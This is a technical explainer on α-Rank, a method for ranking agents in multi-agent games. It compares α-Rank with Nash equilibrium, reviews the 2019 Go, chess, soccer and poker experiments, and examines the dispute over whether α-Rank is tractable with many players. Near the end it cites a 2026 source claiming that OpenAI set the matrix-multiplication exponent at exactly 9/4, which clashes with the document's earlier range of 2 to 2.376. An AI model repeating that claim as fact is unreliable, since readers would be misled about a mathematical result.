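Omidshafiei and colleagues use a biased version of Rock-Paper-Scissors to show how α-Rank differs from Nash equilibrium. Suppose that Paper wins 0.5 from Rock, Rock wins 1 from Scissors, and Scissors wins only 0.1 from Paper, with the loser paying the winner. In the Nash equilibrium, each player uses Rock with probability 1/16, Paper with 5/8 and Scissors with 5/16, as in their example. The single-population version of α-Rank with m = 50 gives these shares:

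| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Paper is far ahead at intermediate α because Scissors, the only strategy that beats it, has only a small advantage. Most Scissors mutants in a population of Paper die out, so Paper lasts a long time. Once α is so large that even this small advantage almost guarantees a takeover, all three strategies last equally long and score 1/3 each. Biggar and Shames, in *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022), take this as a sign that long-run strength is a property of the response graph, which is the same here as in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors.

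Omidshafiei and colleagues respond to the mismatch with Nash equilibrium by arguing that the two concepts have different purposes. Nash equilibrium prescribes how a rational player should mix strategies against rational opponents, while α-Rank describes which strategies survive in the long run and ranks them by how well they resist invasion. At large α, Rock, Paper and Scissors are equally easy to invade, so they tie.

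A player who used the scores as a strategy would choose Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, and would lose 1/6 per game on average to an opponent who always chose Rock. The Nash mixture loses nothing on average to any opponent.

The equal scores describe a population in which mutations are rare and even a slight advantage nearly always wins, but not every process that cycles through the three strategies. For example, the replicator dynamics in this game circle around the Nash equilibrium, and their average over time is that equilibrium, with Paper used 5/8 of the time.

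Still, α-Rank and Nash equilibrium sometimes favour the same strategies. For symmetric two-player zero-sum games, Muller and colleagues prove that at least one Nash equilibrium uses only strategies in the sink of single-population α-Rank. If all wins are also the same size, every Nash equilibrium does. The connection is weaker outside zero-sum games. In the game of Chicken, for example, α-Rank puts all its weight on the two profiles in which one player dares and the other gives way, although the game also has a mixed equilibrium in which all four profiles occur.

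### When only the direction of a payoff difference counts

Within a sink, the limit keeps only the sign of each payoff difference, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Muller and colleagues give an extreme example with five strategies. Four of them, A to D, win and lose large amounts against each other. The fifth, X, beats each of the others by a tiny amount ε, and α-Rank gives X the entire score.

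This result is defensible because nothing beats X, and a pair of players who both use X is a Nash equilibrium. But if the large payoffs in the example are 10 and 100, and ε is 0.01, strategy C loses 1 to A and 10 to D but wins 100 from B. Against an even mix of A to D, C earns an average of 22.25 per game, while X earns 0.01. Evaluators therefore can't tell from α-Rank's score which agent would do best against a varied field of opponents.

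The limit can also be very sensitive to small changes. If X lost to each of the others by 0.01 instead of winning by 0.01, its score would fall from 1 to 0. Pieroth and Bichler note that the limiting scores need not be continuous in the payoffs, and prove that the scores change smoothly at any fixed finite α. Choosing a very large α over a moderate one therefore makes the scores much less dependent on the payoff scale, but the scores no longer reflect the size of payoff differences, so tiny differences can determine the ranking.

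The graph itself could also include more information, as in Biggar and Shames's weighted response graph, where each arrow is labelled with the size of the payoff difference.

### How large is large enough

No single value of α suits every game, because α always appears multiplied by a payoff difference. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small α and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. OpenSpiel's documentation describes a function that does this and plots the shares, and recommends it for games whose range of payoffs is unknown.

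A sweep over α can stop too early. In biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper's share of the stationary distribution stays near 0.7 as α rises from 0.1 to 1, so stopping there would rank Paper first, but its lead disappears at larger values. The plateau lasts until α is large compared with one divided by the smallest payoff difference.

Numerical precision also limits how large α can be. The sweep in Pieroth and Bichler's algorithm starts at α = 0.00001 and doubles it until the program can no longer find a stationary distribution, then uses the last value that worked. In Battle of the Sexes with m = 50, for example, the chance of leaving (O, O) in one step is 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 0.1 but 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ at α = 0.4. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so at α = 0.4 the computer rounds the probability of staying, which is one minus the chance of leaving, to exactly 1. The same happens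 at (M, M). In the computed chain, neither profile is ever left, so a standard solver can no longer determine how to divide π between them.

The loss of precision matters only when there are several sinks. With one sink, π is unique even at infinite α, because there is no other sink to escape to. Games with several sinks and some very small payoff differences are difficult because the probability of escaping a sink may become too small for the computer to represent accurately before α is large enough for those differences to count.

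The perturbed infinite-α variant that Rowland and colleagues describe avoids the sweep. OpenSpiel has an option of this kind with an adjustable noise term, ε. A mutant with a higher payoff takes over with probability 1 − ε, and one with a lower payoff takes over with probability ε, regardless of the size of the difference. Building the matrix therefore only requires knowing which of two payoffs is higher.

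The variant does not always agree with a large finite α. In the Stag Hunt, a large finite α puts almost all the probability on (Hare, Hare), because a player loses more payoff by leaving it than by leaving (Stag, Stag). The variant puts equal noise on every arrow, so only the number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium matters. One mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, so (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) tie. The noise also leaves a small probability on profiles outside the sinks. At ε = 0.01, each of the two mismatched profiles gets 0.5%.

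### Scores for profiles and for single strategies

The single-population version scores each agent, but the version with several populations scores each profile of strategies. For example, OpenSpiel's documentation lists one score for each combination of three strategies in a small three-player poker game.

A profile's score applies to the whole combination of strategies and doesn't measure how much each one contributed. The same strategy may be part of one profile that scores highly and, with other partners or opponents, part of others that score very low.

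To score a single strategy, one adds up the scores of all the profiles in which a given player uses it:

score of strategy σ for player i = sum of π(s) over all profiles s in which player i uses σ

Strategy σ's score for player i is the share of time that player i's population spends on σ. In the meta-game of A, B and C, each agent fills each seat in three of the nine profiles. Each profile has a share of 1/9 at large α, so every agent scores 1/3 in both seats.

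The same agent can have different scores in different seats. The Markov chain does not determine how to combine them into one number, so the evaluator has to choose a method, such as averaging. The scores also depend on which other strategies are in the game, including any duplicates.

Summing π over the profiles that contain each strategy can produce a different winner from ranking the profiles. Suppose π gives 0.4 to (A, X), 0.3 to (B, Y) and 0.3 to (B, Z). The top profile uses A, but the first player's population spends 60% of its time on B.

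Summing the probabilities for each strategy also discards information about which strategies occur together. In Battle of the Sexes, the opera and the movies each score 0.5 for both players. If the players chose independently with those probabilities, they would end up in different places half the time. In the full distribution at m = 50 and α = 0.1, they end up in different places less than 0.01% of the time.

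## The 2019 experiments and the claim of tractability

Omidshafiei and colleagues tried α-Rank on data from five games: Go, chess, simulated soccer and two small versions of poker. The top score in each row below is the first-ranked agent or profile's share of the stationary distribution.

| Test | Players | Strategies per player | States in the chain | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2 (symmetric) | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
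| AlphaZero chess | 2 (symmetric) | 56 | 56 | 0.39 |
| MuJoCo soccer | 2 (symmetric) | 10 | 10 | 0.42 |
| Kuhn poker | 3 | 4 | 64 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 4 | 4 | 256 | 0.08 |
| Leduc poker | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |

The three tests with the most agents are all symmetric two-player games, for which the single-population version of α-Rank needs only one state per agent. The poker tests have a separate population for each player, so they need a state for every profile, and the largest has 256 states.

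### Go, chess and soccer

AlphaGo combines a value network, a policy network and rollouts (quick simulated games played to the end). The test uses seven agents, one for each combination of at least one of these components. The stationary distribution puts all its mass on the version with all three, which agrees with the earlier plots by Tuyls and colleagues.

This was an easy case because the full version beats each of the others, so it is the only sink and must receive the whole score at large α. The seven agents did not include Zen, a program that forms a cycle with two of the AlphaGo variants. The other six agents all score zero, so the final scores do not show which is second best.

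The chess test is larger, with 56 agents taken as snapshots of AlphaZero's neural network at different stages of training. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that the last snapshot, at 99.4% of training, ranked first with a score of 0.39. The snapshot at 93.9% ranked second with 0.22, and the next three scored 0.19, 0.14 and 0.05. These five account for 99% of the distribution.

More training did not always mean a higher rank. The snapshot taken 86.4% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of those at 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. To keep a share at large α, it has to beat or tie with at least one other snapshot in the sink. A very narrow win would be enough, since only the direction of a payoff difference counts in the limit. But the overall ranking changed little as α varied, so it doesn't seem to result from the limit alone.

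Omidshafiei and colleagues also tracked the scores during training by ranking all the snapshots so far at each stage, once with α-Rank and once with the Nash equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly. Both methods gave weight only to fairly recent snapshots, though they disagreed about some of them. Occasionally an older snapshot lost its weight and later regained it. Under α-Rank at large α, this can happen only if a newer snapshot loses or draws against the older one, or against another agent from which the arrows lead back to the older one.

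This comparison was feasible because chess is a zero-sum game, for which a Nash equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. The chess test therefore shows that α-Rank can handle 56 agents, but not that it can rank agents in games where finding a Nash equilibrium takes too much computation.

The soccer data come from two-against-two matches in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each team counts as one player, so the meta-game has two players. Six of the ten agents hold almost all of the distribution, with scores from 0.42 down to 0.04, and the other four score close to zero. The agents form many cycles, which α-Rank was designed to handle, so these data test it better than the AlphaGo data do.

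α-Rank's top three soccer agents are the same three that the study behind the data identified as strongest. α-Rank also includes three more agents in the surviving group. No independent measure of long-run strength exists to check whether those three belong there, or whether the chess snapshot at 86.4% is ranked correctly.

### Poker with two, three and four players

Kuhn poker is a very small card game. Each player starts with two chips, pays one to enter and receives one card from a deck with one more card than there are players. Players can then bet their remaining chip or pass, and the highest card among players who have not folded wins. Omidshafiei and colleagues used three- and four-player versions to go beyond earlier methods, which could analyse only two players with different roles.

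The strategies come from *fictitious play*, a training procedure that adds one strategy per player each round. Strategy 0 plays at random. Strategy 1 is an approximate best response to opponents who use strategy 0, and strategy 2 is an approximate best response to opponents who mix strategies 0 and 1 evenly. After three rounds each player has four strategies, which gives 4³ = 64 profiles with three players and 4⁴ = 256 with four.

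OpenSpiel's documentation lists the highest scores for the three-player game at α = 100:

| Profile | Score |
|---|---|
| (2, 3, 3) | 0.22 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 0.14 |
| (3, 2, 3) | 0.12 |
| (2, 2, 3) | 0.09 |
| (3, 1, 3) | 0.08 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 0.05 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 0.04 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 0.02 |

The profile in which every player uses the latest strategy ranks second, unsurprisingly, because fictitious play trains each strategy against a mixture of earlier ones, not against the other players' latest strategies.

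Adding up the scores for each strategy clearly puts strategy 3 first for the third player, whose population spends at least 74% of its time on it. For the first player, the scores of the listed profiles add up to 0.38 for strategy 2 and 0.34 for strategy 3, but the 56 unlisted profiles total about 0.24, which is enough to reverse that order.

With four players, the scores are more spread out. The top profile scores only 0.08, although that is still about 20 times an equal share among 256 profiles. The profile in which all four players use strategy 3 is among the top five. The ranking is less informative here than in the AlphaGo test, because the populations spend at least 92% of their time in profiles other than the top one.

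Leduc poker has a six-card deck and two rounds of betting. In the experiment, each of the two players has three strategies, which come from the first three stages of Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). This training method resembles fictitious play but uses deep reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. α-Rank puts all the probability in its stationary distribution on the profile (0, 0). Tuyls and colleagues had reached the same result with the replicator dynamics, but they had to choose between equilibria by hand.

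The game is not zero-sum, because the simulator penalises illegal moves. Finding a Nash equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete in general, but it is trivial when each player has only three strategies. There are seven possible sets of strategies that a player might use with positive probability, so one can find an equilibrium by checking 7 × 7 = 49 cases. The argument that α-Rank has a computational advantage therefore depends on complexity theory rather than on these tests.

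### What "tractable" refers to

The abstract of the 2019 paper claims that α-Rank runs in polynomial time in the total number of pure strategy profiles, whereas computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable for general-sum games (those that need not be zero-sum).

The main text is less precise. It gives a running time that is cubic in the number of profiles, but then calls the method polynomial in "the total number of pure strategies". The argument shows only that the method is polynomial in the number of profiles, which can be far larger. With 20 players who have four strategies each, there are 80 strategies but about 1.1 trillion profiles.

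The abstract also describes α-Rank as scaling tractably in the number of agents. Rowland and colleagues explicitly treat "agents" and "strategies" as synonyms. In that sense the claim is correct for a fixed number of players, but it is wrong if "agents" means players, because the chain grows exponentially with their number. Omidshafiei and colleagues cite AlphaZero as evidence that the method is feasible with many agents, but that test had 56 strategies and only two players. Muller and colleagues later made the stronger claim, calling α-Rank tractable in "many-player settings".

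The comparison with Nash equilibrium is fair if both methods start from a complete payoff table. With N players and k strategies each, the table contains N × k^N payoffs, one for each player at each profile. α-Rank's running time is polynomial in that number, while nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in general games. α-Rank doesn't have this advantage in two-player zero-sum games, where a Nash equilibrium can also be found in polynomial time.

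But a running time that is polynomial in the size of the table is still exponential in the number of players, and Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019) object in *αᵅ-Rank* to calling such a method tractable.

### A very large matrix with few entries

Most entries in the transition matrix C are zero, because one step can change only one player's strategy. Of the k^N entries in each row, N(k − 1) + 1 are non-zero, one for each possible switch and one for keeping the current profile.

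With six players and four strategies each, C has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 16.8 million entries. Each row has only 6 × 3 + 1 = 19 non-zero entries, so more than 99.5% of the matrix is zero. Mathematicians call such a matrix *sparse*. A program can save memory by storing only the non-zero entries and their positions.

The following table is for four strategies per player. Dense storage means storing every entry, including the zeros, at eight bytes each.

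| Players | Profiles | Non-zero entries per row | Non-zero entries in total | Dense storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 112 | 2 KB |
| 4 | 256 | 13 | 3,328 | 524 KB |
| 6 | 4,096 | 19 | 77,824 | 134 MB |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 31 | 32.5 million | 8.8 TB |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 61 | 67 trillion | 9.7 trillion TB |

The largest test in 2019 corresponds to the row for four players. With ten players, the matrix would need a data centre if stored in full, but sparse storage lets it fit on a laptop. The non-zero values take about 260 MB, plus some space for their positions.

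With 20 players, the non-zero values alone take 537 TB. The list of scores, with one number per profile, takes another 8.8 TB. Sparse storage reduces the number of entries from k^(2N) to k^N × (N(k − 1) + 1), which still grows exponentially with the number of players, N.

### Solving for the scores

Once the program has the matrix, it must find π. The condition πC = π means that π is an *eigenvector* of C with *eigenvalue* 1. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only rescales it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The condition gives one linear equation per profile, and the scores must also add up to one.

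The usual way to solve n linear equations is to eliminate the unknowns one at a time. Eliminating one unknown takes about n² operations, because it means adjusting up to n other equations with up to n terms each. Eliminating all n takes about n³ operations. General eigenvalue routines also take cubic time, which is where the bound in the 2019 paper comes from.

This bound is normal for a matrix with no zeros, though Omidshafiei and colleagues present it as a benefit of sparsity. Elimination also tends to fill in the zeros as it combines equations. Other solvers make better use of the zeros, but the computation they require still grows with the number of profiles.

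If every player has four strategies, each added player multiplies the number of profiles by 4 and, under the cubic bound, the solving time by 64. Ignoring constant factors, a computer that performs a trillion operations per second would solve for six players in less than a tenth of a second. Ten players would take about 13 days, if the computer had enough memory, and twenty would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

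### Adding agents to a two-player game

The cost grows far more slowly when the number of players stays at two and only the number of agents increases. There are then k² profiles, with 2k − 1 non-zero entries in each row:

| Strategies per player | Profiles | Non-zero entries in total | Dense storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 112 | 2 KB |
| 10 | 100 | 1,900 | 80 KB |
| 56 | 3,136 | 348,096 | 79 MB |
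| 100 | 10,000 | 1.99 million | 800 MB |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 billion | 8 TB |

Even without the single-population version, the dense transition matrix for the 56 AlphaZero snapshots would have taken only 79 MB. A two-player game with a thousand agents in each seat has about as many profiles as a ten-player game with four strategies per player, but its matrix has many more non-zero entries because each player can switch to 999 other strategies instead of three.

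Symmetric games need even less memory. The single-population matrix has no zeros at finite α, since any agent can replace any other in one step, but it has only k rows, one for each agent. For 1,000 agents it takes up 8 MB.

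## The objection that the cost is exponential in the number of players

In two-player games, α-Rank can rank hundreds of agents on an ordinary computer. The dispute is about games with many players, and it began in September 2019, when Yang and colleagues at Huawei's research laboratory in London released the first version of their criticism.

### From a proof to a conjecture

In that version, the critics said they had formally proved that α-Rank's claim to polynomial running time was "not grounded". The claim in the α-Rank abstract is correct, because it is about running time as a function of the number of profiles, and the running time is at most cubic in that number. The critics did show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of players, but this does not contradict the claim.

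α-Rank's inventors answered in discussions with the critics. As Yang and colleagues report the exchange, the inventors suggested that the input to α-Rank is the payoff table itself, and promised to make this clear in later papers. The final version of the criticism, from March 2020, takes the answer into account. It appeared that May in the proceedings of AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. If the input lists every profile, Yang and colleagues now write, "the claims made in the paper are of course correct". They no longer speak of a proof. Instead they conjecture that finding the top-ranked profile is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

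Part of the dispute was over the word "agent", which Omidshafiei and colleagues use to mean a strategy, while their critics use it to mean a player. The 56 chess agents form 3,136 joint profiles in a two-player game, but a game with 56 players has about 7 × 10¹⁶ profiles even if each player has only two strategies.

Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the dispute, though. Muller and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on α-Rank, had written of "many-player settings", and the critics quote that phrase against them. The poker games in which Muller and colleagues tested α-Rank had at most five players. Their training method, a form of PSRO, adds at least one strategy per player in each round and then simulates the missing payoffs. If five players each go from nine strategies to ten, the simulator has to evaluate 40,951 new profiles.

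### Two candidates for the input

An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the length of its input, so the same procedure can be polynomial or exponential depending on what counts as the input.

For α-Rank there are two candidates. One is the list of strategies, with N × k entries, plus a simulator that can play a match at any profile. The other is the payoff table. If each player has eight strategies, their lengths compare as follows:

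| Players | Entries in the list | Payoffs in the table | Non-zero entries in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 128 | 960 |
| 5 | 40 | 163,840 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 80 | 10.7 billion | 76 billion |
| 20 | 160 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

The critics' best argument for treating the list as the input comes from the α-Rank paper itself. Its step-by-step description starts with constructing the payoff table, so the table looks like an intermediate product. The list is also closer to what an evaluator usually starts with, which is some trained agents and a program that runs the game. And the abstract presents α-Rank as a method for "large-scale multi-agent interactions", where constructing the table is the main obstacle. Yang and colleagues conclude that treating the table as given only hides the exponential cost in a preparatory step.

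A defender of α-Rank can reply that game theorists normally measure an algorithm's cost relative to the size of the payoff table. The hardness result for Nash equilibria in two-player games uses this measure, and a comparison between two methods should use the same measure for both. In the table above, C has only about seven times as many non-zero entries as there are payoffs, whether the game has two players or twenty, so if computing and storing the payoffs is feasible, doing the same for the chain probably is too.

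Critics respond to the comparison with Nash equilibrium by arguing that α-Rank's supporters appeared to claim that its cost stays polynomial as players are added, while researchers who call Nash equilibria tractable in zero-sum games make no such claim.

Yang and colleagues illustrate their objection with the travelling-salesman problem, an NP-hard problem in which a traveller must visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. Suppose that someone calls each complete route a "meta-city" and takes the list of all meta-cities as the input. One pass through the list then finds the shortest route, so the running time is linear in the number of meta-cities. But renaming the routes does not make the problem tractable, because 20 cities have about 6 × 10¹⁶ different routes.

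The analogy with the travelling salesman problem fits some games better than others. The 190 distances between 20 cities determine the length of every route, so a list of all the routes and their lengths is just a much longer form of the same input. In a game with arbitrary payoffs, by contrast, no payoff can be derived from the others. The payoff table is then the shortest complete description of the game, and an algorithm that reads all of it does no unnecessary work. Meta-games are closer to the travelling salesman problem, because a simulator and a set of trained agents determine every payoff and together take up far less space than the table of a 20-player game.

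The claim that α-Rank runs in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table is correct, but it gives no reason to expect that α-Rank can evaluate a game with 20 players. For two or three players, it matters much less whether the input is the payoff table or the list of strategies. With two players and k strategies each, the full table has only 2k² entries, which is polynomial in the length of the list.

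### Faster ways to solve for π

If the list is the input, any algorithm that produces the full ranking takes exponential time, because just writing down the k^N profiles takes k^N steps. A faster algorithm could exist only for a shorter output, such as the top profile or the score of a single strategy.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether a better solver would help someone who wants the whole distribution. They considered four standard techniques:

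- The *power method* starts with any distribution over the profiles and multiplies it by C again and again until it stops changing.
- PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, computes the stationary distribution of a random walk in much the same way.
- General eigenvalue routines take time proportional to n^ω for n profiles, where ω lay between 2 and 2.376 according to the bounds that the critics cite.
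- Mirror descent adjusts a candidate distribution in small steps, and after each step it has to turn the result back into a valid distribution, which takes about n log n operations.

All four methods need time and memory that grow exponentially with N. Some other methods for large matrices assume a special structure, such as symmetry, that α-Rank's matrix lacks.

These techniques still differ greatly in running time. Under the cubic bound in the α-Rank paper, a computer performing a trillion operations per second would need 13 days for ten players with four strategies each. One multiplication in the power method uses only the 32.5 million non-zero entries, so the same computer finishes it in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. For 20 players, a multiplication takes a little over two minutes if the machine can hold 537 TB of entries, and a thousand multiplications take about 37 hours.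 The cubic bound gives 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Memory is therefore a tighter limit than arithmetic, at least for chains that converge quickly.

The critics' summary of running times leaves out the number of multiplications, which can be enormous even in a tiny game. In Battle of the Sexes with m = 50 and α = 0.1, a power method that starts with all the probability at (O, O) needs roughly 900,000 multiplications before the probabilities of (O, O) and (M, M) differ by less than 0.01. At α = 0.2 it needs about nine billion. These counts are high because the chain rarely escapes from a sink. The number of players isn't the cause, since the game has only two players and four profiles.

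### Is the top profile NP-hard to find?

Yang and colleagues conjecture that finding only the top-ranked profile is NP-hard. They reason that the problem would be in NP if one could check in polynomial time that a proposed profile ranks first, and NP-hard if the check took exponential time. They believe that the check requires the whole stationary distribution, which takes exponential time to compute.

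That reasoning fails because one slow procedure isn't evidence that every procedure is slow. A program could sort 20 numbers by trying all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, yet sorting is easy. Even a proof that every check takes exponential time would show only that the problem lies outside NP, and a problem can lie outside NP without being NP-hard. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one has to show how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it quickly.

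The conjecture is also imprecise about its input. A list of N × k strategies contains no payoffs, so the input must include some short rule that produces them.

With that addition the conjecture is true. The critics give no translation, but the formula for potential games gives a short one, starting from *maximum-cut*, a classic NP-hard problem. The problem consists of a set of points, some of them joined by lines with positive weights. The task is to divide the points into a left group and a right group so that the lines between the groups have the largest possible total weight.

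The maximum-cut problem becomes a game if each point is a player with two strategies, Left and Right, and a player's payoff is the total weight of its lines to players on the other side. When one player switches sides, its payoff and the weight of the cut change by the same amount, because only that player's lines are affected. The weight of the cut is therefore a potential for the game. α-Rank always puts the profile with the highest potential first, so its top profile is a maximum cut.

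For example, suppose there are three players, A, B and C. The line between A and B has weight 3, the line between B and C has weight 2, and the line between A and C has weight 1.

| Division | Weight of the cut | π of each of the two profiles (m = 50, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 5 | 0.496 |
| A alone | 4 | 0.0037 |
| C alone | 3 | 0.00003 |
| All on one side | 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Each cut corresponds to two profiles, because swapping the two groups leaves the cut unchanged. These two profiles always tie, and either of the top two solves the problem.

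With 100 players there are about 10³⁰ profiles, but at most 4,950 weights describe the game. An algorithm that found α-Rank's top profile in time polynomial in the length of this description would also solve the maximum-cut problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. The argument needs only two strategies per player and works for every positive, finite α. It doesn't extend to the perturbed infinite-α variant, because the potential formula doesn't hold there.

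In this game, one Nash equilibrium is obvious, while α-Rank's top profile is NP-hard to find, which reverses the usual comparison. If every player tosses a fair coin to choose Left or Right, both sides offer the same expected payoff, so nobody can gain by choosing differently. This equilibrium gives no information about which cut is best, but the example shows that α-Rank is not always easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium in games with many players.

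The scores of single strategies are trivial here too, but only because mirror-image profiles tie, which gives Left and Right a score of 0.5 each for every player. If one player receives a small bonus for choosing Left, and only one division has the greatest weight, the strategy scores at large α identify that division and are as hard to find as the division itself.

A different argument, also absent from the critics' paper, needs no assumption about P and NP. Suppose that all players share the same payoff, which is 1 at one hidden profile and 0 everywhere else, and that the evaluator can learn a payoff only by running the simulator. A game with a shared payoff is a potential game whose potential is that payoff, so the hidden profile ranks first. Until the evaluator tries that profile, every trial returns zero and rules out only the profile tried. The search takes k^N − 1 trials in the worst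 case, because the one profile left must then be the hidden one. Trying profiles in random order takes about half as many trials on average, which is almost 6 × 10¹⁷ for 20 players with eight strategies each.

A Nash equilibrium is again easy to find. Any profile that differs from the hidden one in at least two players' strategies is an equilibrium, because no player can reach the payoff of 1 alone. All but 140 of the 1.15 × 10¹⁸ profiles are pure equilibria, and 141 trials are enough to confirm that a given profile is an equilibrium.

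The top rank can be nearly meaningless in such a game. At m = 50 and α = 0.1, the hidden profile has 134 times the share of any other profile, but its share is only about 10⁻¹⁶ because there are so many profiles. At α = 1, its share is 99.9%.

Both arguments concern the worst case. Few evaluators will meet a game whose payoffs are zero at all but one profile. In real meta-games, similar profiles tend to have similar payoffs, which an algorithm may be able to exploit. For maximum cuts, fast algorithms find divisions close to the best, but these may not be good enough for a ranking. In the three-player example, the second-best cut has 80% of the greatest weight but less than a hundredth of the top profile's share. The arguments still rule out a method that is fast for every game with many players. The critics' own algorithm, which samples profiles instead of storing the whole matrix, is not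 such a method, and they acknowledge that its worst-case guarantees are similar to α-Rank's.

### The price in dollars

Since the theoretical argument turns on the choice of input, Yang and colleagues also made one about money, which they call a "non-refutable metric". They accepted the inventors' position, assumed that the payoff table was free, and priced only the construction of C. By their count this takes

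**10 · k^N · N(k − 1)**

arithmetic operations, or ten for each possible switch. They assumed an Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics processor that performs at most 5.6 trillion operations per second and rented for $0.90 an hour. Their conclusion was that 20 players with eight strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars, which they equate with the world's entire spending on computer hardware.

For 20 players and eight strategies, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, which would take the processor about 80,000 hours and cost about $72,000. The published figure is about 14 million times higher, so it does not follow from the formula.

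| Players, with eight strategies each | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | less than a cent |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | $72,000 |
| 25 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion |
| 28 | 3.8 × 10²⁸ | $1.7 trillion |

Neither the preprint nor the conference paper states an assumption that would explain the gap. Storage and the computation of π can't explain it, because the critics expressly exclude both. They also can't have counted the zeros in the matrix by mistake, because at one operation per entry the full matrix would cost about 6 × 10¹⁹ dollars, which is far too much to explain the gap.

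The error is large but has a limited effect, because each additional player multiplies the cost by more than eight. The formula reaches a trillion dollars at 28 players instead of 20, so the critics' broader conclusion, that α-Rank cannot go beyond tens of players, still holds. Their stricter claim, that more than ten players are unaffordable on a reasonable budget, depends on the number of strategies. By this formula, ten players cost almost nothing with eight strategies each, but $44 million with 100 each.

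Storage is a much bigger obstacle than arithmetic. For 20 players with eight strategies each, the non-zero entries of C take up about 1.3 billion terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost $26 billion. A program could avoid storing C by recomputing each entry when the solver uses it, but it would still have to store the payoff table, which takes up about 180 million terabytes.

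The critics also estimated how much computation went into the payoff tables behind the 2019 tests. Their estimates use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Test | Petaflop/s-days | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | 1,413 × 7 | $207 million |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1,181 × 7 | $172 million |
| AlphaZero, chess | 17 × 1 | $352,000 |
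| MuJoCo soccer | 0.053 × 10 | $4,100 |
| Leduc poker | 0.006 × 9 | $420 |
| Kuhn poker | under 0.0001 × 256 | under $1 |

The costs in the expensive rows appear to be for training the agents, not for playing matches between them. Yang and colleagues say they looked up how many processors each project had used for training and for how long. Where they could not find this, they counted the operations for forward and backward passes through the neural network. Backward passes occur only when an agent learns, since it needs only forward passes to choose its moves.

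The multipliers support the same conclusion. They are supposed to be numbers of profiles, but the one for chess is 1, which matches the single training run that produced all 56 snapshots. Those snapshots form 1,540 pairings. The multiplier for Go is 7, the number of agents, although seven agents form 21 pairings. Multiplying by seven also exaggerates the cost of training, since the seven AlphaGo agents were different combinations of the same few components. The dollar amounts are hard to reproduce too. The critics put the first row at 1.9 million days on one processor, which at $0.90 an hour would cost about $41 million, a fifth of the stated sum.

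Training agents does take compute, but someone who wants to rank existing agents has already trained them, and any other rating method would need trained agents too. For Go and soccer, Omidshafiei and colleagues took the payoffs from published tables, so they did not have to play the matches either.

A fairer estimate would count matches, and for games with many players it supports the critics better than their own figures do. Suppose a 20-player match takes only a thousandth of a second on a machine that rents for $0.90 an hour. With eight strategies per player, one match at each profile would cost about $290 billion, four million times as much as constructing C. One match is rarely enough because results vary by chance, and a hundred matches per profile would cost $29 trillion.

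## Attempts to avoid listing every profile

An evaluator who has a complete payoff table must still compute the stationary distribution π, and some solvers take many orders of magnitude longer than others. Researchers have looked for faster solvers and have also tried ranking a small part of the game, adding strategies as they go. If the players are interchangeable, symmetry removes most of the states before any solver starts.

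### Three ways to compute π

*Eigenvalue decomposition* works on the whole matrix, including the zeros, and Yang and colleagues report that OpenSpiel's version of α-Rank used it. For n profiles, the time grows as n^ω, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a paper OpenAI published in November 2026 puts ω at exactly 9/4. However, n itself still grows exponentially with the number of players. If ω is 9/4 and constant factors are ignored, a computer performing a trillion operations per second would need 35 seconds for ten players with four strategies each, and 39 million years for twenty.

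*Power iteration*, the power method from the previous section, uses only the non-zero entries of C, so each multiplication takes little computation. The number of multiplications needed depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the chain's distribution.

*Simulation* estimates π without building the matrix. At each step, the program picks a random player and a random alternative strategy, looks up the change in that player's payoff, and makes the switch with fixation probability ρ. The share of steps spent at each profile is the estimate of π. This requires two payoffs per step and one counter for each profile visited.

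For ten players with four strategies each, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue decomposition | 8.8 TB | about 10¹⁸ operations with the usual cubic routine |
| Power iteration | 260 MB, plus the positions of the entries | 32.5 million multiplications per step |
| Simulation | one counter per visited profile | one fixation probability per step |

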